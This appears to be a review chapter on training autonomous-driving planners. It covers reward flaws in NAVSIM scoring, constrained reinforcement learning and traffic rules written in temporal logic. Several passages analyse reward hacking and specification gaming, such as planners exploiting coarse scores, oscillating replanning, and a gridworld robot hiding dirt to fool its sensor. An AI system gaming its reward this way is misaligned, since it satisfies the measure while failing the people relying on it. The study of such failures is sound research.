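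The pass-or-fail comfort test does little to distinguish smooth trajectories from rough ones. Only 0.14 per cent of evaluations failed it, so nearly every trajectory receives the two comfort points. For DiffusionDrive and the human drivers, the largest reading in a scene averaged about a third of its limit, so a planner that roughly doubled its accelerations would usually still pass. DiffusionDrive v2 chooses among 800 candidate trajectories, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes several candidates shared the highest score. On average, 147 candidates tied in these scenes, some nearly straight and others visibly wobbling.

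A finer comfort score would help only partly. DiffusionDrive v2 stayed ahead of v1 under each of three continuous versions, although the strictest cut its lead on the difficult scenes by about a third. All three still measured the motion after the controller had smoothed it.

That smoothing can be considerable. After reinforcement learning, the peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak acceleration along the road rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². Zhu and colleagues also smoothed DiffusionDrive v2's plans directly, which removed at least 70 per cent of the heading jitter but changed the average score by less than 0.01. In one scene, a clearly oscillating plan scored 0.979, while the human driver scored 0.878.

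### NoRD, where most measures improved

Rawal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also used the PDM score as the main reward in *NoRD*, but their planner's direction compliance, lane keeping, comfort and heading jitter all improved along with the score. They started from a weak planner that had learned from only 80,000 examples. The planner assembles each trajectory from a fixed vocabulary of 2,048 half-second segments taken from recorded human driving. On a second dataset, they used a reward based on human ratings instead.

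NoRD's first attempt used the same kind of advantage formula as ReCogDrive and raised the score only from 0.767 to 0.772. The problem was the division by the standard deviation of each scene's scores. If half the trajectories for a difficult scene crash and score 0 while the other half score 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are −1 and +1. In an easy scene where half score 0.90 and half 0.92, the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are again −1 and +1. A small gain in progress then counts as much as avoiding a crash. Without the division, NoRD reached 0.856.

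Zhu and colleagues measured slightly lower scores before and after training, but a similar gain, which they traced mainly to the gates. The share of scenes in which NoRD passed both gates rose from 81.7 to 92.3 per cent, while progress within those scenes stayed at about 0.85. NoRD's plans became slower and shorter, but its average progress subscore still rose by 0.091, because a scene that fails a gate counts as zero progress. So NoRD learned to stay on the road and avoid collisions, which is what people would want.

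NoRD may have done better than ReCogDrive for several reasons. It had more room to improve, since the weak planner was failing gates in almost a fifth of scenes. Its vocabulary may prevent some of the wobbling that can occur when a planner chooses positions freely. The algorithms also differed, and ReCogDrive's division by the standard deviation may have given more weight to small gains in progress. Zhu and colleagues did not run the matched experiments that could separate these explanations.

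### Gains that reverse when the car replans

NAVSIM scores a single plan, but a car on the road keeps replanning, and each plan changes the situation in which the next is made. Zhu and colleagues tested planners under these conditions in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. They used 288 scenes from a set chosen because an earlier planner had failed there, and each planner replanned every half second for four seconds.

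The experiment compared two ways of carrying out the plans. In one, NAVSIM's controller and car model followed them. In the other, called playback, the simulator put the car at the exact positions in the plan. Each planner's first plan was identical in both conditions.

| Planner | PDMS with controller | PDMS with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
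| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

After optimisation, three of the five planners did better when run with the controller but worse when run with playback. For Qwen-Drive, reinforcement learning cut the number of scenes in which the car left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but raised it from 26 to 111 with playback.

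Qwen-Drive's successive plans suggest what went wrong. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83 per cent of the plans after reinforcement learning had the car slowing down half a second later, but at that point the next plan usually set a higher speed. In 196 scenes this happened at all seven updates. One car went from 18 to 62 km/h in four seconds and left the road, although most of its plans may have looked reasonable on their own. When the car had to keep to its first plan for the full four seconds, switching to playback lowered the score by only 0.005.

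The condition in which all five planners improved is probably the more realistic one, because a real car has inertia and a controller. But the gain depends on the planner and controller together, so it may not carry over to a vehicle with a different controller. Each test also covered only four seconds, with traffic that did not react.

### What the extended score repairs

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe the second version of NAVSIM and its Extended PDM Score, or EPDMS. It adds gates for driving direction (DDC) and traffic lights (TLC):

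$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

LK stands for lane keeping. HC checks comfort over the recorded past motion as well as the new plan, and EC checks whether consecutive plans produce similar motion.

The direction gate depends on how far the car travels against traffic within one second. It is 1 under 2 metres, 0.5 from 2 to 6 metres, and 0 beyond that. Passing the van at 10 km/h would therefore halve the score, and passing at 30 km/h would reduce it to zero. To avoid punishing sensible manoeuvres, Cao and colleagues added a filter that waives a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too. Their example is briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle.

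With this filter, whether the car may pass the van depends on what one driver did on one day. Passing is a violation if that driver waited, but if that driver passed, even recklessly, the direction gate does not penalize a car that does the same. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures because people do not always drive safely. The filter has also made scores harder to compare, and *DriveFuture* (2026) uses separate names for results from before and after the filter was corrected.

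The new gate does seem to discourage driving against traffic. When TOAD searched for a high PDMS, the candidates with the highest predicted score drove against traffic more often. A version that searched for a high EPDMS showed no such increase. Rescoring the old trajectories with EPDMS also cut DiffusionDrive v2's advantage over v1 from 0.029 to 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Under EPDMS, a gain on one term in the weighted average can still offset a loss on another. ReCogDrive-2B's score still rose by 0.019 despite its worse lane keeping. In scenes that pass every gate, a 0.058 drop in lane keeping lowers the score by only 0.007, and a 0.023 rise in progress offsets that. The extra terms also barely reduced ties. In 269 of the 450 difficult scenes, more than one of DiffusionDrive v2's candidates still tied for the top score, compared with 274 before the terms were added.

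The second version of NAVSIM also tests whether a planner can recover from small deviations. It scores the planner on the original scene, then on synthetic camera views from positions near where the car might have ended up, and multiplies the two scores. Across 83 planners, the combined score matched full-simulation results better than a single-stage score did ($R^2$ of 0.8 compared with 0.7). On this test, the gains of both ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive vanished, while NoRD's score rose from 0.178 to 0.257. But the match with full simulation may weaken once planners train on the new score, a risk that Zhu and colleagues argue applies to benchmark scores in general.

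### Reward hacking or lost resolution

Much of this evidence concerns lost resolution, meaning that better and worse driving can get the same score. The 42 wrong-way trajectories are a clear example. They show that a planner could drive against traffic without losing points, but because researchers built them, they don't show that any planner learned to do this to raise its score.

The heading jitter probably isn't reward hacking either. If jitter raised the scores, smoothing the plans should have lowered them, but on average it made almost no difference. More likely, the plans drifted away from the smoothness learned through imitation because the new reward did little to preserve it. Passengers may notice little of the jitter if the controller filters it out.

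TOAD's search comes closest to reward hacking. The search optimized only the predicted score, and in the difficult scenes, one round raised the PDMS of the candidate with the highest predicted score by 0.008 but reduced its direction compliance, which people care about, from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD does not normally drive such trajectories, however. Its full method also penalizes discomfort and straying from the original plan, and after ten rounds its direction compliance was 0.931, compared with 0.906 for the highest-scoring candidate.

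Qwen-Drive's road departures under playback are the most serious failures in the study, but they are hard to classify. The reward scored each four-second plan separately and had no term for consistency between successive plans, which is a specification gap. The planner had also never trained under playback, so unfamiliar conditions may explain some of the failures. Retraining it with playback and the same score at every update would help separate the two causes.

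## Constrained reinforcement learning: limits in place of weights

The PDM score gives a scene zero if the car crashes, but scores are then averaged across scenes, so good driving in other scenes can still make up for the crash. In constrained reinforcement learning, the engineer counts collisions or other harms separately from the reward, as a safety cost, and sets a limit on it. The policy is trained to earn as much reward as it can within that limit, and extra reward can't make up for exceeding it.

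The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, define it as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with added cost functions, each with its own limit:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k, \quad k = 1, \dots, K$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_{C_k}$ is the expected total of the $k$-th cost over a drive, and $d_k$ is its limit. If a drive with a collision has a cost of 1 and any other drive has a cost of 0, then $J_C$ is the share of drives with a collision.

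### Two policies and one limit

Suppose training can produce only two policies. The cautious one earns a return of 8 and collides on 1 per cent of trips, while the faster one earns 10 and collides on 5 per cent. The collision limit is 2 per cent of trips, which keeps the arithmetic simple but is far too high for a real car.

With a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ points per collision, the cautious policy scores $8 - 0.01\lambda$ and the brisk one $10 - 0.05\lambda$. The scores are equal at $\lambda = 50$. If the penalty is smaller, the brisk policy scores higher but breaks the limit, and if it is larger, the cautious policy scores higher but leaves half the allowance unused.

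The best solution within the limit is to mix the two policies. If the car drives briskly on a share $q$ of its trips, its collision rate is $0.01 + 0.04q$, which reaches 0.02 at $q = 0.25$. This mixture earns 8.5. No fixed penalty makes it the only best choice, because at a penalty of exactly 50 both policies and every mixture of them score 7.5. The best policy in a CMDP may therefore have to choose at random, as Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) note in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*.

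Real training offers many policies between these two, and some fixed penalty will often lead to much the same driving as the limit. But the engineer has to find that penalty, and it may stop working when anything else changes. If someone doubles all the rewards, the two policies earn 16 and 20, and the break-even penalty rises to 100. With a penalty of 60, the cautious policy used to score higher, but now the brisk one does, so the collision rate goes from 1 to 5 per cent. Under the limit, the car still drives briskly on one trip in four.

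The limit applies only to the average, however. Passengers on the brisk trips face a 5 per cent risk, two and a half times the limit. The average can also be within the limit even if some places are dangerous. If the car encounters a double-parked van on one trip in a hundred, a policy that hits the oncoming car every time adds only one percentage point to the collision rate, and can stay within the limit by driving carefully everywhere else.

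Discounting weakens the limit further. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) uses ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99. With these values, a collision ten seconds into the drive adds only about 0.37 to the cost, so a limit of 0.02 would allow more than 5 per cent of drives to end in such a collision.

### Letting training set the penalty

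The usual way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty but adjusts the size of the penalty during training. With one cost, the combined objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

and $\lambda$, the multiplier, is never negative. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its drives.
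2. Measure the average cost, $J_C$.
3. Update the policy to increase the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
4. Change the multiplier to $\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the change.

If the policy has more collisions than the limit allows, the penalty grows. If it has fewer, the penalty shrinks and reward counts for more.

For the same two policies, suppose that $\lambda$ starts at 5, $\eta = 1{,}000$, and each round of training finds the better policy for the current multiplier.

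| Round | Multiplier | Better policy | Cost minus limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Brisk | +0.03 | 35 |
| 2 | 35 | Brisk | +0.03 | 65 |
| 3 | 65 | Cautious | −0.01 | 55 |
| 4 | 55 | Cautious | −0.01 | 45 |
| 5 | 45 | Brisk | +0.03 | 75 |
| 6 | 75 | Cautious | −0.01 | 65 |
| 7 | 65 | Cautious | −0.01 | 55 |
| 8 | 55 | Cautious | −0.01 | 45 |

Rounds 5 to 8 then repeat indefinitely. The policy is brisk in one round out of four, so the average over rounds is exactly the best mixture. But an engineer who stops training keeps only the latest policy, which either breaks the limit or is more cautious than necessary.

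A neural network changes more gradually than this, and it can learn to mix its actions, but the multiplier still adjusts late. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the result as a cycle of too little penalty followed by too much. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports such swings in two Lagrangian methods that trained a car to follow a path, and unstable behaviour in vehicle-in-the-loop tests of the policies. The researchers trained each method with only one random seed and were promoting a rival method, so the result is little evidence of how often this happens. Belouadah and colleagues reduce the delay by adding a correction that acts as soon as the policy exceeds the limit. Its size depends on how sharply the cost responds to changes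 in the policy.

An earlier method, Constrained Policy Optimization, avoids the slow-moving multiplier. Joshua Achiam and colleagues published it in 2017, applying CMDPs, already an established subject, to deep neural networks. At each update, the algorithm considers only policies close to the current one, because its predictions are reliable only there. Among those whose predicted cost is within the limit, it picks the one with the highest predicted return. According to Belouadah and colleagues, methods of this type have strong theoretical guarantees but need computationally intensive matrix calculations, and simpler methods have done as well or better in tests. The driving experiments below mostly use Lagrangian methods.

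### Constrained GRPO

In February 2026, Girgis and colleagues applied limits to the second version of NAVSIM. Their planner is a three-billion-parameter vision-language model that writes its trajectory as text. They first trained it to imitate human drivers, using about 92,000 NAVSIM scenes, and then used reinforcement learning on 11,000 more.

The reward was the weighted-average part of the extended PDM score. Three of the gates became costs, each limited to 1 per cent of scenes: causing a collision, leaving the drivable area and driving against traffic. The researchers left out the traffic-light gate because the planner almost always passed it.

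The underlying algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares a group of trajectories for each scene, here 16, in the same way as ReCogDrive. The obvious way to add costs is to combine everything into one number per trajectory and then normalise it:

$$S_i = \lambda_R R_i - \sum_k \lambda_k C_{k,i}, \qquad A_i = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{std}(S)}$$

In this version the reward has a multiplier too, $\lambda_R$, and all the multipliers add up to 1.

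The division can cancel the multipliers. Suppose all 16 trajectories in a scene stay on the road, avoid collisions and differ only in progress. Then $S$ varies only through $\lambda_R R$, its standard deviation is $\lambda_R$ times that of $R$, and $\lambda_R$ drops out of the advantage. The planner learns to make more progress at full strength, even if training has cut $\lambda_R$ to 0.01 because the car keeps leaving the road in other scenes. Likewise, if the trajectories differ only in whether they leave the road, the size of that cost's multiplier makes no difference. In general, the effective multiplier is

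$$\tilde{\lambda}_k = \lambda_k \, \frac{\text{std}(C_k)}{\text{std}(S)}$$

so it depends on how much each quantity happens to vary within the group, and changing one multiplier alters the effective size of the others.

Girgis and colleagues saw this in training. Progress kept increasing for a long time even as the multiplier for leaving the road rose almost to its maximum and the reward's multiplier fell towards zero. The planner never reached the 99 per cent target for staying on the road. In a small grid world with fixed weights, a weight of 0.01 on stepping into lava reduced lava visits almost to the minimum. Cancellation would explain both results.

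Their remedy is to normalise the reward and each cost separately and apply the multipliers afterwards:

$$A_i = \lambda_R \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)} - \sum_k \lambda_k \frac{C_{k,i} - \text{mean}(C_k)}{\text{std}(C_k)}$$

A multiplier of 0.01 now has a small effect in every scene. The researchers acknowledge that this normalisation does not exactly preserve the original objective. For example, the normalised cost of leaving the road is about 3.9 if one trajectory in 16 does so, but only 1 if half of them do. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same separation to train a robot arm.

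The tests used 450 difficult real scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones in which the car starts from a slightly wrong position. The first three columns of numbers are for the real scenes.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays on road | Progress | EPDMS, real | EPDMS, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, EPDMS as reward | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
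| GRPO, informed fixed weights | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined normalisation | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate normalisation | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Limits did better than fixed weights, and the planner gave up some progress to stay on the road. The researchers based the informed weights on the imitation policy's behaviour and gave 80 per cent of the total to staying on the road. Other weights might have done better, so a wider search would make the comparison more convincing.

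Using the extended score as the reward lowered the planner's performance on that score. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the gates. A trajectory that fails any gate scores zero, so improving it in other ways doesn't change the reward.

PPO-Lagrangian applies the same limits with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and needs a second large network to predict future rewards and costs. It had the fewest collisions and the highest score on synthetic scenes. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from having limits rather than from the new algorithm.

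In the tests, the planner with separate normalisation left the road in about 7 per cent of the real scenes and 17 per cent of the synthetic ones, although the limit was 1 per cent. A CMDP limits the average cost over the situations used in training, which does not guarantee that the limit will hold in harder ones. Even in training, the algorithm may fail to bring the cost within the limit.

### Fewer violations, more standing still

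Li and colleagues compared a Lagrangian method with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, trained without a limit, at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. With the limit, violations, which include collisions and traffic offences, fell from 21.1 to 12.4 per cent of trips. But the share of trips on which the car froze and ran out of time rose from 3.5 to 13.1 per cent, so it completed about three-quarters of its trips either way. The limit helped more in a harder test, a left turn through dense traffic. Violations fell from 35.3 to 23.1 per cent, freezing rose from 3.3 to 9.4 per cent, and completed trips rose from 61.3 to 67.8 per cent. These figures are averages over three training runs whose results differed widely.

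Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained cars in the CARLA simulator with limits on a cost that counts broken driving rules. With a strict limit of 0.02, the collision rate was 0.143, compared with 0.262 for plain PPO, but the car completed only 7.7 per cent of its route on average. Loosening the limit to 0.1 raised the collision rate to 0.170 and route completion to 23.6 per cent. That was the highest route completion among the main methods they compared, and cars trained with another safe-learning method hardly moved.

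These policies drive poorly, and with three runs per method the collision rates overlap heavily. Tightening the limit also did not steadily reduce collisions. The collision rate was 0.273 with a limit of 0.05 and 0.229 with a limit of 0.001. The strict policy finished with an average cost of 0.25, more than ten times its limit, and a multiplier of only 0.03. Training lasted 100,000 steps, which may have been too few for the multiplier to grow.

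### Stricter forms of limit

One way to avoid the problem with averages is to set a limit at every state. If $h(s)$ is positive in unsafe states, the policy must keep $h(s_t) \le 0$ at every step of every drive. A Lagrangian method then needs a separate multiplier for each state. Since there are infinitely many states, a second neural network has to estimate the multipliers. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, a paper on highway driving from a 2023 conference, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025) interpret the multiplier as zero where the car is safe, finite at the boundary, and infinite where the car can no longer satisfy the constraint. In practice, they treat any value above a threshold as infinite.

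A multiplier for each state can make the car careful near a hidden pedestrian without slowing it on an empty road. A single multiplier penalises both situations at the same rate, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues say tends to make policies too cautious in safe places and still unsafe in dangerous ones. But they also found that the network that outputs the multipliers makes training less stable. It can spread a penalty from a dangerous state to safe ones nearby, and it can lose the penalty for a dangerous state that the policy no longer visits.

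In the intersection test, a method of this type had violations on 13.6 per cent of trips and froze on 22.1 per cent. Both figures are worse than those of the ordinary Lagrangian method, which uses a single multiplier. A limit at every state also depends heavily on how the engineer defines an unsafe state. If a state is unsafe whenever someone might step out from behind the double-parked van, the car can never pass. A policy that learned such a limit can still break it on the road, unless a filter checks each action.

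Chance constraints limit how often a drive may go badly wrong:

$$P\big(C(\tau) > c\big) \le \delta$$

If the cost is whether a collision occurred, a chance constraint is the same as a limit on the average, but the two differ for costs that build up. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds a car spends too close to cyclists, with an average limit of two seconds per trip. The car could meet that limit by spending 100 seconds too close on one trip in fifty and none on the others. A chance constraint could instead require that at most one trip in a thousand exceeds five seconds, though it would count a trip with six seconds the same as a trip with 100.

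The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of a cost is its average over the worst fraction $\beta$ of trips, so it reflects how bad the bad cases are. Suppose one policy has a minor collision of severity 2 on one trip in a hundred, and another has a serious collision of severity 20 on one trip in a thousand. Both average 0.02 per trip. Over the worst thousandth of trips, the first averages 2 and the second 20, so a limit of 5 on that average would rule out only the second. The choice of $\beta$ matters, because over the worst hundredth both policies average 2.

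Li and colleagues use CVaR in the objective itself, training the car to maximise its average return over the worst quarter of outcomes. Without its action filter, this policy had violations on 10.1 per cent of trips and froze on only 0.1 per cent. It also used several networks to estimate returns, so CVaR may not fully explain these results. Using an even smaller fraction of outcomes made the estimates for ordinary traffic so pessimistic that the car froze, while ignoring the worst cases led to more violations.

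### A faulty reward inside every limit

Stricter limits do not help if the fault is in the reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that a policy can satisfy all its safety constraints and still exploit a reward that fails to capture what people want. For example, a collision limit would not have made the cars stopped on the ramp merge, because a stationary car there causes few collisions. Nor would it have stopped the CARLA cars from sitting through green lights to collect their reward at the next red light.

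An engineer who knows about an exploit can define a cost for it. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tried this with a simulated cleaning robot. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and its reward depended on a sensor that could not distinguish the two. It learned to hide dirt and never delivered any. Osei then added a cost for hiding dirt and for still carrying some at the end. With this cost, the robot hid nothing and delivered two of the four pieces, but it finished still carrying a third, which counts as an exploit under the same cost.

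Osei used a fixed penalty in training, but also proved a guarantee for a hard limit. In this small world, the improvement measured by the sensor equals the dirt delivered plus the cost. If the robot can commit at most $K$ offences per episode, the dirt delivered is at least the measured improvement minus $K$ in every episode, not just on average.

The proof works because Osei built the world and knew every way to fool the sensor. Nobody has a complete list of such exploits for a city street. In the merging example, a limit on waiting time at the ramp would probably have worked, but an engineer would first have had to realise that cars might stop there.

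### Choosing the cost and the limit

Constrained methods can still use weights within the cost. In the intersection study, closeness to other vehicles and the road edge has a weight of 1, collisions and leaving the road have a weight of 5, and the total has a limit of 0.2. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also weight the rules in their cost. In both cases, a policy can break one rule more often if it breaks another less often. Separate limits, as in Constrained GRPO, prevent this trade-off, but each limit needs its own value.

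A collision limit strict enough for real roads is hard to use in training. Suppose the limit is one collision per million trips and each round of training simulates 10,000 trips. A policy exactly at the limit will have no collisions in 99 rounds out of 100, so the multiplier drifts towards zero. When a collision occurs, the measured rate is at least a hundred times the limit. Engineers can instead count more common events, such as close passes, but a policy may reduce those without reducing collisions as much.

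A limit can also be too strict for the available policies. If the two-policy example had a third option, staying parked, which earns 0 and never has a collision, the best solution under a limit of 0.5 per cent would be to drive cautiously on half the trips and stay parked for the other half. If no policy can meet a limit, the multiplier keeps rising until the reward hardly matters. Girgis and colleagues warn that one impossible limit can also stop progress on the others, and they know of no good way to choose limits that are certain to be achievable.

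Every limit on the collision rate implies a penalty per collision. Raising the limit in the example from 2 to 3 per cent increases the best return from 8.5 to 9, which is 50 points for each additional collision. That is also the fixed penalty at which the two policies scored the same. The earlier calculation went the other way, from the penalty to the crash rate. If a point were worth a dollar, the 2 per cent limit would amount to accepting a collision to gain $50. An engineer who finds that penalty absurdly low should tighten the limit.

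The best argument for limits may be that people outside the company can discuss them. Girgis and colleagues prefer yes-or-no costs because the limit is then how often a behaviour may occur. A regulator can compare "one at-fault collision in a million trips" with the record of human drivers and check it against crash reports. A collision weight of 500 can be interpreted only by someone who knows the units and all the other weights. Publishing the limit would show how much risk the company had decided to accept, though it would not fix a faulty reward.

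The rate still needs a clear denominator. The scenes in Constrained GRPO last four seconds. If they represented ordinary driving, a limit of 1 per cent would allow one at-fault collision every 400 seconds, which is less than seven minutes.

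## Writing traffic rules in formal logic

Any limit on violations depends on an exact definition of a violation. Collisions are fairly easy to define, but traffic law also forbids following too closely, driving too fast for the conditions and holding up traffic without good reason. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, noted that it is nearly impossible to check a car's position, speed and acceleration against a concept like "maintaining safe distance" without first making it concrete.

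Traffic rules can be written in temporal logic, which combines true-or-false statements about a traffic scene with operators for time, such as "always" or "at some point in the last three seconds". Many rules need these operators because they describe a sequence of events. For example, a photograph can show that two cars are too close together, but not that one has just cut in front of the other.

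### From the law to a formula

In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated a set of German highway rules in four steps:

1. They collected the relevant law from Germany's road traffic regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a treaty on which many countries base their national rules), court decisions and legal commentary.
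2. They restated each rule in precise ordinary language, which lawyers could check.
3. They defined the true-or-false statements that the rule needs, known as predicates.
4. They combined the predicates into a formula.

One rule requires a car to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to avoid a collision even if that vehicle suddenly stops. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car has a fixed time to restore a safe distance. Writing this rule in formal logic takes four predicates.

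| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| Same lane | The two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common |
| In front | The other vehicle's rear is ahead of the ego vehicle's front |
| Cut-in | The other vehicle straddles two or more lanes, including the ego vehicle's, and is heading towards the ego vehicle's lane |
| Safe gap | The distance between them exceeds a minimum that depends on both speeds |

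With a recovery time of three seconds, the formula is:

$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{same lane} \land \text{in front} \land \neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,3]}\big(\text{cut-in} \land \mathbf{P}(\neg\,\text{cut-in})\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safe gap}\Big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", $\mathbf{O}_{[0,3]}$ means "at least once in the last three seconds" and $\mathbf{P}$ means "at the previous time step". A cut-in has just begun if it is happening now but was not happening at the previous time step. So the formula requires a safe gap to any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle began cutting in within the last three seconds.

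A monitor is a program that checks the formula against a drive. At each time step it receives the truth values of the predicates and works out whether the formula holds. For example, if the minimum gap stays at 40 metres and another car starts to cut in 25 metres ahead, that car is 15 metres inside the minimum gap.

| Time since cut-in began | Gap | Exception applies | Safe gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
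| 0 s | 25 m | Yes | No | Satisfied |
| 2 s | 33 m | Yes | No | Satisfied |
| 4 s | 38 m | No | No | Broken |
| 6 s | 42 m | No | Yes | Satisfied |

Because $\mathbf{G}$ covers every moment, the failure at four seconds breaks the rule for the whole drive. The table also shows a weakness in the formula, which puts no condition on the ego vehicle during the first three seconds. The vehicle could even speed up towards the other car, as long as it restored the gap by the deadline. A lawyer reading the ordinary-language version would presumably expect the ego vehicle to start dropping back.

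Maierhofer and colleagues ran their monitors on several-second recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Of these vehicles, 62.9 per cent kept the safe distance, 77.9 per cent kept to the speed rule, and only 36.6 per cent obeyed all eight rules tested. The recordings can't show whether most people break the law within a few seconds of driving or whether some of the formulas are stricter than the law as police and courts apply it.

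A high compliance rate can also be misleading. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extended the method to intersections. Its stop-sign rule requires a car that passes the stop line to have stood still in front of it for three seconds at some earlier time. About 90 per cent of the vehicles recorded at two German intersections complied, but most of them never passed a stop sign. An "if-then" formula counts as satisfied whenever its condition is false, so a car on the main road automatically counts as complying. Many drivers who did face the sign rolled through slowly or stopped on the line or just past it.

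### Measuring how far a drive breaks a rule

A true-or-false result gives a planner little help in choosing between two bad trajectories. Signal temporal logic (STL) therefore also gives each formula a number, its robustness, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it breaks it. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, set out the standard definition. It starts with a margin for each predicate, such as the actual gap minus the required gap, and combines the margins as follows:

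$$\rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi), \qquad \rho(\varphi \land \psi) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)\big)$$

$$\rho(\mathbf{G}\,\varphi) = \min_t \rho(\varphi, t), \qquad \rho(\mathbf{F}\,\varphi) = \max_t \rho(\varphi, t)$$

$\mathbf{F}$ means "at some future moment". "Always" takes the worst moment, and "at some moment" takes the best.

Suppose the required gap is 40 metres and a car has gaps of 45, 41 and 38 metres at three successive moments. Its margins are 5, 1 and −2, and the robustness of "always keep a safe gap" is the smallest of these, −2. A second car that spends a whole minute at 38.1 metres has a robustness of −1.9, so it ranks better than the first car even though it was too close for far longer.

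Halder and colleagues show the same problem with a broken-down vehicle blocking the lane, much like the double-parked van. Two trajectories pull out equally far to pass it, but only one then returns to its lane. Both have the same robustness for the rule about staying in the lane, because their furthest distance outside it is the same.

The worst moment can also depend on the units. Suppose a formula combines the safe gap with a speed limit, and a car is 2 metres too close and 3 km/h too fast. In km/h, the margins are −2 and −3, so the speeding determines the result. In metres per second, the speed margin is −0.83, so the gap determines the result. As with weighted rewards, engineers have to put the quantities on comparable scales.

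Researchers have proposed many other measures. Averaging the margins takes account of every moment, but a plain average of 5, 1 and −2 is +1.3, so a car that broke the rule would pass. Halder and colleagues require any measure they use to be sound, meaning that a score of zero or more guarantees the trajectory satisfies the formula. Some averaging measures are sound but still give odd results when a formula has several parts. In one example, a trajectory violates one part by 100 and satisfies another by only 0.1, and the combined score of −50 greatly understates the violation.

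Time robustness measures how long a predicate stays true or false. It would rank the minute-long violation as worse, but it could not distinguish a minute at 38.1 metres from a minute at 5 metres. Halder and colleagues combine size and duration by adding to the size of a violation its duration, as a share of the planning horizon, multiplied by a weight $w$. With a horizon of one minute and a weight of 1, the brief dip to 38 metres still scores −2, but the minute at 38.1 metres scores −2.9. With any weight below 0.1, the brief dip again ranks as worse. Anyone using this measure therefore has to decide how many metres of closeness count as much as a minute of violation.

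### Planning and training with formulas

A monitor can check a drive afterwards, but a planner can also use the formula to choose a trajectory. The strictest way is to consider only trajectories with a robustness of at least zero. Halder and colleagues instead define a cost:

$$c(\tau) = -\min\big(0, \rho(\tau)\big)$$

The penalty is zero for a trajectory that satisfies the rule and grows with the size of the violation for one that breaks it. Positive robustness is cut off at zero so that the planner isn't rewarded for dropping far behind the traffic. A planner that maximised robustness would favour a gap of 200 metres, which scores +160, over one of 45 metres, which scores only +5, whereas the penalty is zero for both.

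Finding the best trajectory is difficult because the minimum and maximum operations make the objective function non-smooth. Exact methods often need many yes-or-no variables, which makes computing time grow exponentially. Smooth approximations are faster but measure something slightly different. Sometimes no trajectory satisfies every rule, so the planner also needs a priority order for the rules.

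A planner can also obey every rule within its horizon and still be heading for a violation. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. If the car plans only two seconds ahead, every trajectory looks legal until the sign comes within range. By then the truck may be blocking the way back into the right-hand lane.

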